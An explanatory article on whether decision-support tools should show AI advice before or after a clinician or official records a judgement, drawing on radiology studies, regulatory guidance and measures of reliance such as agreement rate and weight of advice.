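# Showing AI advice before the human decides: effects on accuracy and reliance in decision-support tools

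## What does it mean to show AI advice before the decision?

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person information or advice about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists use such tools to look for tumours, and judges use them when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. If the advice comes from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the tool's designer must also decide when to show it. The most common arrangement in published studies is to show the recommendation with the case, before the user has recorded an answer. The main alternative is to have the user answer first.

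### One X-ray, four arrangements

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared these two arrangements in a study of 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-ray images of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings per image, the radiologist estimated a likelihood, marked the finding present or absent, and noted whether a colleague should give a second opinion. The AI tool averaged the output of eight image-recognition networks to estimate the likelihood of each finding, and put a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Suppose one of these radiologists opens an image of a dog's chest, and the tool has a red triangle for one finding.

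Under AI-before, the image, the AI's percentages and the triangle all appear when she opens the case, and she can look at them in any order. The tool stores only one set of answers, so nobody can tell what she would have answered without the AI.

Under AI-after, she first sees the image without the AI's advice and enters provisional answers for the findings. She then presses a button to show the percentages and triangles, and may revise her answers. The tool stores her answers from before and after the advice. The eight radiologists who worked this way changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, a number equal to about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI had disagreed.

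With advice on request, the AI's output stays hidden until the user asks for it. Users don't have to enter their own answer first, and if they never ask, they decide unaided. A well-designed tool records whether and when the user asked. In experiments, however, the request is often mandatory. *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (Gomez et al., 2025) reviewed 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions and found 14 set-ups in which participants requested the AI's answer itself. The request was optional in only three of them. In the other eleven, every participant had to request the answer, so the request step only delayed the advice.

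The last arrangement keeps the two judgements separate. The radiologist reads the image without ever seeing the AI's output, the tool stores both answers, and a rule or another person combines them. The rule can be a simple average, as in one study reviewed by Gomez and colleagues. Breast screening has long used a version of this without AI, in which two radiologists read the same mammogram independently and an arbitration step settles their disagreements. An AI system can replace one of the radiologists.

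Double reading can easily fail to keep the two readings separate, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women and saw the annotations of the first reader, which was sometimes an AI model, as they worked. The researchers chose this design to study how second readers behave. When the first reader was the AI, the second reader was working in an AI-before setup, even though the overall procedure was a form of double reading.

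### Where the line falls

The terms AI-before and AI-after come from *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). An arrangement is AI-before when the tool shows the person the AI's answer for a case, without being asked, before the person has recorded a judgement on that case.

The definition depends on when the person records an answer, because no tool can observe when she makes up her mind. A radiologist may form a view of the chest image in the first second, before she looks at the triangle, and the arrangement is still AI-before. Conversely, someone in a hurry can enter careless provisional answers just to unlock the AI's output, and the arrangement is then AI-after in form only. Something similar happened in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), in which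 43 doctors were supposed to diagnose written cases themselves before consulting a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Six of them did not always follow the procedure, and some pasted in the case without their own answers.

An "answer" can be a mark on an image as well as a diagnosis. Imaging software comes in two broad kinds: detection programs, which mark suspicious areas, and diagnosis programs, which judge, for instance, whether a marked area is benign or malignant. Both give advice as meant here, since a radiologist who sees a circle around a spot on the lung has already learned that something may be there.

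Four awkward cases show what the definition includes.

An arrangement is AI-before if the advice, such as a risk score, is visible before the person decides, even if nobody looks at it. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, propose that an output a person fails to notice is probably not an interaction, while one she notices and ignores is, because ignoring it is a response. Assigning study participants to AI-before therefore does not guarantee that they read the advice, and the measured effect will mix those who did with those who did not.

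A drug alert fires only after a doctor has entered an order. The order is a recorded judgement, so this is AI-after, even though the doctor never thought of the order as provisional. Unlike a second opinion, the alert responds to the doctor's plan and may offer no independent view of the patient. Everett and colleagues trace this approach to earlier work on software that critiques care plans. A doctor who has learned to expect such alerts may also take the absence of one as approval, which makes the absence a kind of advice.

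An AI system that moves urgent images to the front of a radiologist's queue without diagnosing them falls outside the definition on a strict reading. But a radiologist who knows how the queue works can infer that the first image probably shows something serious. If the queue carries a label such as "suspected collapsed lung", the radiologist doesn't need to make that inference, and the arrangement is plainly AI-before. Gomez and colleagues have a category that covers the unlabelled version, "secondary assistance", in which the AI supplies information that bears on the decision without resolving it.

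Having an AI system draft the report for a clinician to edit is arguably the strongest form of AI-before. The draft already contains the AI's answer, so the clinician has to act only to disagree. On the Mars platform, by contrast, every answer started at "no", so a radiologist had to act even to agree with a red triangle. In *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023) expected reports that mix AI and human text to become the norm, and argued that for legal reasons readers must be able to identify every AI contribution. A hospital could turn the same software into AI-after by withholding the draft until the clinician has entered her own findings.

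### The names in different fields

Researchers in several fields have studied these arrangements and have named them separately.

| Arrangement | Research on human–AI interaction | Trials of AI in diagnosis | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-before | One-step workflow, AI-first assistance, concurrent paradigm | AI as first opinion | Concurrent reading |
| AI-after | Two-step workflow, AI-follow assistance, human-first workflow, sequential paradigm | AI as second opinion | Second reading |
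| Advice on request | Request-driven assistance, "on demand" | – | – |
| Separate judgements, combined afterwards | – | – | Independent double reading |

Gleeson and colleagues define concurrent reading as one in which the radiologist has access to the AI's results while interpreting the images. In second reading, she turns the AI on after she has read the scan. Second reading does not quite match AI-after, because it does not always require the radiologist to record her findings before she looks at the AI's marks.

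Concurrent and second reading are ways of using software, and one program can often be used for both. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026), a review of studies on lung nodules in CT scans, includes one such program. Regulators can still specify the way of reading in a product's approval. The US Food and Drug Administration's September 2023 clearance of a dental X-ray program, reproduced online by Innolitics, describes the program as "concurrent read" software. In 2017 the agency authorised a breast MRI program for use as a second reader, according to RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook on the regulation of radiological devices.

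Imaging also uses the term "first reader", which has no everyday equivalent in the other fields. A first-reader AI goes through the images alone, and the radiologist checks only what it has marked, whereas in ordinary AI-before she still reads the whole image. Skipping the rest of the image saves the most work but also makes this approach the most exposed to the AI's omissions. *Low‐dose computed tomography lung cancer screening* (2022) warns that a person may never see a nodule that the AI fails to mark. When Gleeson and colleagues wrote in early 2023, no authority had licensed an AI system for this role in clinical work. They worried that junior radiologists on call would use second-reader products this way regardless. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, still described regulation and the need for very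 high accuracy as obstacles.

The term "first reader" has other meanings. *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence* (2022) uses it for AI marks that are already on the image when the radiologist starts, which Gleeson's group would call concurrent reading. In breast screening, the first reader is the first of two readers, human or machine. Anyone comparing imaging studies has to check what the radiologist saw.

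Published descriptions often give too little detail to tell whether the AI's advice came before the human's decision. Woolley and colleagues had two people and six language models classify 15 clinical trials from their registry entries. The combined classifications had 13 trials showing the AI's output first, but the researchers found the sequence hard to determine from the entries, and whether a trial used AI-after was among the questions with the lowest agreement. Full research articles are easier to classify. Gomez and colleagues identified 131 sequences of interaction in studies published up to June 2023. Of these, 67 were AI-before, 28 were AI-after and 25 involved a request, with some sequences counted in more than one category.

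### Four ways for advice to go wrong

Overreliance means following AI advice that is wrong. In the X-ray case, this happens if the red triangle is beside a finding that the dog does not have and the radiologist marks it present. Radiologists had many chances to overrely on the AI with the Mars images, because Fogliato and colleagues had favoured images on which experts disagreed, and only 52% of the AI's flags matched the reference answer, which came from a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists. The radiologist in the X-ray case might have made the same mistake without the AI, and measures of reliance differ in how they treat that possibility.

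Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right, for example when the triangle is correct but she leaves the finding at "absent". Swaroop and colleagues point out that AI-after may encourage this, because experts who have already put time and effort into an answer may pay less attention to the recommendation.

Anchoring happens when information seen early pulls a later judgement towards it. The 60% threshold for the triangles illustrates this, because a finding the AI rates at 59% is almost as likely to be present as one it rates at 61%. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present, and 48% of those just above it. Radiologists who answered before seeing it marked 25% and 40%. Some increase is natural because the AI's ratings were a little higher above the threshold, but the increase was larger among radiologists who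 saw the triangle first.

A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor, which may partly explain why the Mars radiologists revised so little. The person's answer can anchor a language model too. Everett and colleagues instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in a sample of 58 cases, the system's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, against 3% when it had not. The two judgements are therefore separate only if neither the person nor the AI sees the other's answer first.

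Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of searching and checking for oneself. For example, the radiologist agrees with each triangle on the list and moves on to the next dog. She then misses whatever the AI missed, which on the Mars images was 18% of the findings that the panel considered present. Unlike anchoring, which can affect someone who has examined the whole image, automation bias involves skipping part of the examination.

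The order in which a person sees the case and the advice may change how often the final decision is right, and the Mars study shows why the effect could go either way. On the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least, radiologists with AI-before were right 96% of the time when the AI was right, against 94% with AI-after. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Seeing the advice first seems to have helped a little when the advice was good and hurt somewhat more when it was bad, so the overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. Over all findings, the two groups were right 91% and 90% of the time, a difference too small for a study of 19 people to distinguish from chance.

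## Why do so many tools show the advice first?

Researchers often treat showing the advice first as the normal design for a decision-support tool. That is roughly true of experiments and public administration, but medical imaging has a long tradition of second reading, in which the clinician reads the image before seeing the software's output. There seems to be no count of how many products on the market use each design.

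### How common is it?

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call "AI-as-advisor" the dominant way to use predictive AI alongside human experts. The AI recommends a decision, and a human accepts or rejects it. This description doesn't specify whether the human forms a judgment before or after seeing the advice. For example, a doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion still has an AI adviser. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, observe that current practice makes algorithmic advice a constant part of the process, but they also don't specify the order.

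The nearest thing to a count of tools that show advice first is still the review by Gomez and colleagues, in which about half of the 131 sequences are AI-before. Those sequences come from experiments, though, and experimenters may prefer AI-before because it needs only one answer per case.

The evidence from public administration is more direct. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report that systems in use typically assess the case and display the result first. An official then validates or modifies the result without ever stating their own judgement. The main example is RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The paper cites two earlier papers for the general pattern, so this is an informed description, not a survey.

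These systems show the score first because the official's job is to check it. Agudo and colleagues describe her as an addition to an automated process, there because lawmakers want a person to catch wrong or biased outputs. If she had to assess each prisoner herself before seeing the score, she would be doing a different and slower job, and the agency would lose much of the time it had hoped to save by automating.

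Imaging programs differ in when they show advice. Gleeson and colleagues, describing the market in early 2023, reported that most commercial programs had been validated as concurrent or second readers, but they did not say how many were in each group. Fujioka and colleagues wrote in 2024 that many approved products use second reading. They also list 18 imaging programs that the Japanese regulator approved between September 2019 and May 2024, with each program's maker, image type and function, but not its reading mode.

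Larger inventories have the same gap. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 692 AI-enabled devices by the end of July 2023, more than three quarters of them for radiology. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 104 products for interpreting medical images that the FDA cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Of these, 59% were triage programs, which flag urgent cases for early review, and 19% were detection programs. The paper describes detection and diagnosis programs as helping clinicians during interpretation, which fits both concurrent and second reading.

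In Europe, manufacturers must write a statement of each device's intended use. In *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) checked these statements for 139 products against six items. One item was the operating principle, which ideally includes how the user should work with the output, for example concurrently or for triage. They credited 116 statements with this item, but one of these described the product only as software for "prioritization of radiographs and emphasis of abnormalities", which leaves open whether a radiologist should look at the emphasis before or after her own reading. Only seven statements contained all six items. Counting reading modes from documents like these would have been hard.

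### Advice that clinicians don't have to look for

One influential argument for showing advice unasked is older than today's AI. Kawamoto and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 trials of decision support in medicine and looked for features that predicted success. They found four:

- the clinician received the advice automatically, as part of her normal work;
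- the advice arrived at the time and place of the decision;
- it recommended an action and did not merely assess the patient;
- a computer generated it.

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 30 improved clinical practice. None of the systems that clinicians had to consult on their own initiative succeeded in the trials.

Developers came to use Kawamoto's results as a checklist. *Quality of prenatal and maternal care* describes software for antenatal and maternity clinics in rural sub-Saharan Africa and compares the program with that list feature by feature. The developers could not meet every item. For instance, staff sometimes had to enter the same data twice because patients could also visit clinics without the software. A rule against double entry fits poorly with AI-after, because a clinician who records a provisional answer and then a final one enters much the same thing twice.

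These trials support AI-before less than they may seem to. They compared advice that appeared automatically with advice that clinicians had to request. A drug alert is automatic and appears at the time and place of the decision, but it is a form of AI-after. The trials are therefore mainly evidence against advice on request, and they don't show that advice works better before the doctor decides than immediately afterwards.

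Many of the programs reminded clinicians of an established guideline, and researchers counted them as successful when more patients received the recommended care. If the guideline is sound, getting doctors to follow it more often is a reasonable goal. But an AI system that estimates a diagnosis will be wrong for some patients, and a design that makes doctors follow it more often will also make them follow its wrong estimates more often.

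Later reviews found modest average benefits and did not settle the question of timing. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* notes that some trials produced large increases in recommended practice, while others found little change or unintended harm. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* summarises a 2020 analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8 percentage points. It also reports on a review of 162 randomised trials, in which the more successful systems tended to advise patients as well as practitioners and to require a reason for overriding a recommendation. Requiring a reason is separate from the timing of the advice, but like showing the advice first, it makes agreeing with the tool less work than disagreeing.

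Low use may explain some of the disappointing trials. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, point out that clinicians often use these systems little, and that researchers had not studied this systematically. A tool that displays its advice with the case at least doesn't depend on clinicians opening it. That is a good reason to show advice automatically, but it doesn't establish that clinicians then make better decisions.

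### Shorter reading times

In imaging, the main practical argument for showing AI advice first is that concurrent reading is faster than second reading. A reader who does both stages of a second reading properly will almost inevitably take longer, because the AI's marks can only add to her work, whereas in concurrent reading they can replace some of her searching.

*Pricing and cost-saving potential for deep-learning computer-aided lung nodule detection software* gathered published reading times for software that detects small lung growths on CT scans. Reading a scan without AI took 162 seconds on average. Concurrent reading saved 77 seconds (95% confidence interval 47 to 107). In the two studies of second reading, from 2019 and 2021, it added 33 and 41 seconds. If these averages held in practice, a radiologist reading 50 scans would save about an hour with concurrent reading and spend about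 half an hour more with second reading.

The comparison is rough because the figures come from different studies with different programs and readers. An unaided reading took 156 seconds in one of the second-reading studies and 296 in the other. In a 2022 study of concurrent reading, one radiologist's time per scan fell from 226 to 151 seconds and another's from 321 to 184. Slower readers have more time to save, so part of the difference between the two methods could be due to who took part.

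Direct comparisons suggest the same, though less precisely. Gleeson and colleagues cite several studies in which concurrent reading was faster than second reading and performance was minimally poorer. They caution that these studies often tested only one task and that the wider evidence is limited and inconsistent. A radiologist reading a chest CT in a hospital also has to examine the heart, the bones and much else, so saving a minute on one kind of abnormality may make less difference to the whole examination. In one study they cite, an AI tool did not lengthen the reading of 40 general chest CTs, and in five cases it led to additional findings that required action.

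The time saved also depends on the type of case. According to Gleeson and colleagues, AI assistance in breast screening shortened the reading of normal mammograms and slightly lengthened the reading of abnormal ones. This suits screening, where most images are normal. A specialist clinic that sees mainly suspicious cases might save no time.

Marks shown at the start can save a radiologist time even when a person made them. *The impact of trained radiographers as concurrent readers* used 369 CT scans from a British lung-screening trial. Radiographers, who normally take the images, marked possible nodules, and radiologists then reviewed those marks and looked for anything the radiographers had missed. The radiologists averaged 7.2 minutes per scan with the marks and 9.1 minutes when reading alone. They found 90.8% of the nodules instead of 77.5%, but their false detections rose from 0.33 to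 0.60 per scan. These times cover only the radiologists, so the radiographers' time would have to be subtracted from any saving for the hospital. An AI system can provide the marks much more cheaply, which helps explain its appeal.

Better detection was not enough to get older nodule-detection software into routine use, partly because second reading took radiologists extra time. Gleeson and colleagues call the software's acceptance surprisingly low, given that using it as a second reader gave significantly better results than a radiologist working alone. They say that radiologists consider it a "time-thief". Experienced radiologists already found an acceptable share of nodules, and the additional step meant dismissing false alarms and spending time on spots of doubtful importance.

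Outside tasks of this kind, the time advantage is less certain. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who see the AI's recommendation first are faster and more confident. But Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable difference in time between their two groups of veterinary radiologists, although the AI-after group rated the AI lower for speed. A developer who relies on users' impressions could therefore overestimate how much time AI-before saves.

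### Advice that comes too late

Some advice is useful only if the person gets it before looking at the case. Triage programs, which reorder the radiologist's queue, are the clearest example. *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes their main benefit as earlier diagnosis and treatment of time-critical conditions, such as a blocked artery in the brain. A flag would be worthless if the program released it only after the radiologist had read the scan, because it could no longer move that scan up the queue.

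The FDA authorised the first triage program in 2018, for stroke. McNamara and colleagues found that triage had been the most frequently cleared type of product since 2019, and that all 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage programs. So a large share of AI imaging products on the American market show some output before the clinician reads the scan, only for speed.

A triage flag has a narrower purpose than a diagnosis. Triage programs do not mark the suspicious area on the image, and the FDA has reminded healthcare providers by letter that the stroke programs are not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blocked artery. McNamara and colleagues note that the core study for clearance tests the program on its own. A triage product can therefore reach the market without a study of how the flag affects the radiologist's reading. This lighter requirement may be one reason there are so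 many of these products, though McNamara and colleagues do not claim this.

Showing advice during a live procedure also lets the user act on it before the procedure ends. Fujioka and colleagues describe a breast ultrasound program, approved in Japan in November 2020, that outlines suspicious areas on the screen during the examination and shows where the probe is. The examiner can move the probe back and look again while the patient is still there. If the outlines appeared only after the examination, the examiner might have to repeat the scan. Fujioka and colleagues consider concurrent reading suitable for emergencies and for analysing images during operations, for much the same reason.

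Urgency only partly explains why so many tools show the advice first. A screening mammogram or a prisoner's risk assessment can usually wait another minute while someone records a provisional answer, so designers of those tools need a different reason.

### The cost of answering first

Showing the AI's advice after the clinician gives a provisional answer requires a place to record that answer and time to enter it. In ordinary work, the clinician's answer is often the report or the prescription, so a developer has to add a form that serves no other purpose. The extra work depends on the task. A yes-or-no answer takes a second, but radiologists in the Mars study had to look through a form covering 33 findings before they could see the AI's output.

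She then has to reopen a case she had considered finished. Fogliato and colleagues compare this to returning to a task after an interruption, when people have to recall where they were and what they had already considered. They also cite psychological reasons why people dislike changing an answer, such as the tendency to look for evidence that supports their existing view. One study they cite, by Kirkebøen and colleagues, found that people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though the reversals had led to better outcomes.

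This fits what the Mars radiologists reported. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice found the AI less useful, and some of those reluctant to use it in future complained that it did not fit well into their work. The numbers were small, and part of the difference could be chance. But a company has a commercial reason to avoid a design that annoys its customers, whatever the effect on their decisions.

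The extra work of answering before seeing the AI's advice also depends partly on the tool's design. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists could assess only a few findings at a time, or review only their disagreements with the AI, perhaps later. Either change would reduce the work without showing the AI's answer from the start. The extra work is therefore a stronger argument against clumsy designs than against showing advice after the person decides in general.

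### Is there a reason of accuracy?

Another argument for AI-before is that it leads to better decisions. If the AI is more accurate than its users, and users tend to keep their own first answers, then drawing them towards the AI's answers will correct more mistakes than it causes. The Mars study roughly fits the premise, since the AI alone was correct on 94% of the findings, more than either group of radiologists working with it.

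The argument depends on the AI being better at the cases its users will face. An AI system can do well in testing but worse at a hospital with different patients or equipment, and users may not notice for some time.

Another argument for the accuracy of concurrent reading is that the AI's marks draw attention to abnormalities the reader would have missed. This is a good reason to use detection software, but second reading has the same benefit. If the studies that Gleeson and colleagues cite are right, second reading is slightly more accurate for detecting lung nodules, so a hospital that chooses concurrent reading for that task gives up a little accuracy to save time.

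Showing the advice first can still be sensible for a hospital with a long backlog, where reading every scan this week may do more good than reading each one slightly better next month. It is harder to justify if the department has no backlog, or if missing a finding would do much more harm than taking a few more minutes of a specialist's time.

### What the rules require

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the FDA's guidance on decision-support software prescribes an order.

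Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, including tools for assessing job applicants and claims for public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and mentions in particular systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output.

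A provider could plausibly meet these duties with training, a warning and an override button, and still show the AI's recommendation from the start. The Act's most specific procedure applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, but they may know the system's result before they look for themselves.

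The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many high-risk systems. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI that forms part of a product already subject to EU safety rules.

In the United States, the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which programs for health professionals are exempt from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself. A developer can meet this condition by displaying the reasons beside the recommendation, without requiring the professional to answer first. In the 2022 version, the agency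 warned that automation bias is a greater danger in urgent situations, because people have little time to consider other information. Urgent situations are also where the case for early advice is strongest. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026 but still did not prescribe whether the tool's advice or the professional's answer should come first.

Programs that analyse medical images cannot use this exemption, so they have to go through the FDA's device rules, where the reading mode affects the evidence a manufacturer has to collect. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* describes the agency's 2012 guidance on detection programs, which pairs each mode with a type of study. For a second reader, the study is sequential, meaning that radiologists read each image without the AI and then with it. For a concurrent reader, it is a cross-over study, in which the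 same radiologists read the images once with the AI and once without it, with a gap long enough for them to forget the images. The sequential study is usually easier to run because both readings can take place in one session. This may be one reason why second reading became so common among older imaging products, despite the time it takes.

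## How are accuracy and reliance measured?

To compare AI-before with AI-after, researchers need to know how often people reach the right answer, and how much they follow the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. Accuracy is easy to measure if researchers know the correct answers. Reliance is harder to measure, especially under AI-before, because people see the advice before they answer, so there is no record of what they would have answered alone.

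### When do the two arrangements tie?

Every case belongs to one of two groups: those where the AI is right and those where it is wrong. If q is the AI's accuracy, then:

final accuracy = q × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − q) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

For any person and any arrangement, overall accuracy is the average of accuracy when the AI is right and accuracy when it is wrong, weighted by how often each happens. If AI-before raises accuracy by G points over AI-after when the AI is right, and lowers it by L points when the AI is wrong, the overall difference is q × G − (1 − q) × L, where q is the AI's own accuracy. The two arrangements are equally accurate when q = L / (G + L). AI-before gives more accurate decisions when q is above that value, and AI-after does when q is below it.

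In the Mars study of veterinary radiologists, for example, when the AI was right, accuracy was 96% with AI-before and 94% with AI-after, so G is 2. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 62% with AI-before and 66% with AI-after, so L is 4. The two arrangements would be equally accurate overall at q = 4/6, or an AI accuracy of about 67%. At the AI's actual accuracy of 94%, AI-before is more accurate by 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 4, or about 1.6 points.

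These numbers only illustrate the method. Fogliato and colleagues give standard errors of 1 point for each of the first two figures and 2 and 4 points for the other two, so the gaps are about as large as their uncertainty. If the true loss were 8 points instead of 4, the tie would move to 80%. If it were zero, AI-before would never fall behind. The four figures cover only the least contested findings, while the AI's 94% covers all findings.

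The calculation also assumes that G and L stay the same when q changes, but they may not. Someone who keeps noticing the AI's mistakes will probably check it more carefully, so a tie calculated for one AI system is a poor guide to a much better or worse one.

Overall accuracy can be misleading when most answers are "no". In the Mars study, only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present. A radiologist who marked everything absent would have missed all 91 but still been right 93% of the time, a higher accuracy than either group of radiologists in the study achieved. Researchers therefore report missed findings and false alarms separately. With AI-before, radiologists missed 16% of the findings that were present and wrongly marked 8% of those that were absent, against 17% and 9% with AI-after.

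### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the AI's. Researchers can calculate it no matter when the tool shows its advice.

The switch rate is the share of first answers that people change after seeing the advice. It depends on which cases researchers count. The AI-after radiologists at Mars changed 70 answers, which is about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI, but only 0.7% of all their answers. The second figure is lower mainly because they had already agreed with the AI on most findings and had nothing to change, so it is weak evidence that they resisted the advice.

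For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 40%, the AI says 80%, and the doctor settles on 52%. She moved 12 of the 40 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

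Weight of advice is undefined if the first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. A doctor who starts at 40, hears 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3. Averages can also hide how individuals responded. A mean of 0.3 could result from everyone moving about a third of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it and the rest ignoring it.

None of these measures takes into account whether the advice was right. Researchers can add that by sorting cases according to the first answer, the advice and the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses four outcomes:

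| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative AI reliance covers cases where the person's first answer is wrong and the AI's advice is right. It is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the right answer. If a doctor has 20 such cases and switches to the right answer in 12, her relative AI reliance is 0.6. Relative self-reliance covers cases where the first answer is right and the advice is wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person keeps the first answer. If the doctor has 10 such cases and keeps her answer in 7, her relative self-reliance is 0.7.

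The table defines overreliance more narrowly than many studies do. A study that counts every agreement with wrong advice as overreliance will include cases where the doctor and the AI independently made the same mistake. The table excludes these cases because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

Other studies use similar terms for different things. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), "appropriate reliance" means agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, which is the same as accuracy when the question is yes-or-no. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), an experiment on decision support in industrial tasks, measures "intended reliance", which is how willing participants say they are to rely on the system in future. Such results are weak evidence about behaviour because people may not do what they say.

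### The missing first answer

Switch rate, weight of advice and the four outcomes all require a first answer, and AI-before has none. Suppose the doctor sees the AI's 80% with the case and enters 52%. The tool stores the same 52% whether her answer alone would have been 40%, 20% or 52%, but the weight of advice would be 0.3, 0.53 or 0, respectively.

This has affected which arrangements researchers study. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Twenty used AI-after and four used AI-before, with some using both. Much of the detailed evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, although many tools in use don't require this.

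A control group can partly fill the gap. If one group judges the cases alone and another judges them with AI-before, the difference in their agreement with the AI estimates how far the advice moved people's answers on average. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) instead compares each person's agreement before and after the advice. In a study that compares AI-before with AI-after, the provisional answers of the AI-after group can serve as an imperfect control, since people who know that help is coming may try less hard.

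In a cross-over study, each person reads the cases both with and without the AI, which removes differences in skill between groups. But a radiologist may give a different answer on another day even without advice, so a change between her two readings of a case isn't necessarily due to the AI. The method is therefore better for measuring the AI's average effect than its effect on a single case.

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, went further and estimated how often people switch without observing any first answers. Their 60 online participants sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", in alternating blocks with and without AI advice. The unaided blocks showed how skilled each person was and how hard each picture was. From these, a statistical model estimated θ, the chance that a given person would have been right about a given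 picture alone. If the AI is right, then:

chance of a right final answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Here α is the chance that a person who disagrees with the AI switches to its answer. If people would be right 70% of the time alone and are right 85% of the time when they see correct advice, then α is 0.15 / 0.30, or one half. The researchers also ran an AI-after experiment with 75 people, where they could observe switches directly, and found similar patterns.

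That is encouraging, but the model assumes that someone who sees the advice first still forms her own answer and then decides whether to abandon it. Critics of showing AI advice first worry that she may never form one, in which case α still describes how closely her answers follow the AI's, but not how she reached them.

### Why high agreement doesn't prove overreliance

A careful expert will usually agree with an AI that is usually right, so high agreement alone doesn't show deference. At Mars, final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings with AI-before and 89% with AI-after. The AI flagged only 11% of findings and the radiologists marked 14% as present, so someone who marked 14% at random would still have agreed with the AI 78% of the time, mostly on findings that neither marked as present.

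Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show how little one can learn from the agreement rate alone. Their participants decided whether to grant each of 12 loans, and the AI was right about eight. Suppose two people each agree with the AI on eight loans, an agreement rate of 67%. One accepts all the right recommendations and rejects all the wrong ones, so she gets 12 out of 12. The other accepts the four wrong recommendations and only four of the right ones, so he gets 4 out of 12.

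*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* lists an agreement rate above the AI's accuracy as one sign of excessive reliance. If an AI is right 80% of the time and someone follows it 90% of the time, she must have followed wrong advice in at least 10% of cases. But a low agreement rate doesn't rule out excessive reliance, as the person with four correct loans shows. A better sign on the paper's list is a higher acceptance rate for wrong suggestions than for right ones.

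Judging each decision by whether the advice turned out to be right can also be unfair. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case, and a doctor can't tell which cases are the exceptions, it is sensible for her to follow it every time, even though she will sometimes be wrong as a result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and they separate the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which can occur even when people follow it about as often as they should.

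Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on ten yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in seven, and the evidence is good enough to tell which. If the doctor follows the AI in all ten, she relies on it too much and gets seven right. If she follows it in seven, her rate of reliance is ideal, but she gets only four right if those seven include all three of the AI's mistakes. Warning her to trust the AI less would not help much, because she has trouble telling its good advice from its bad advice.

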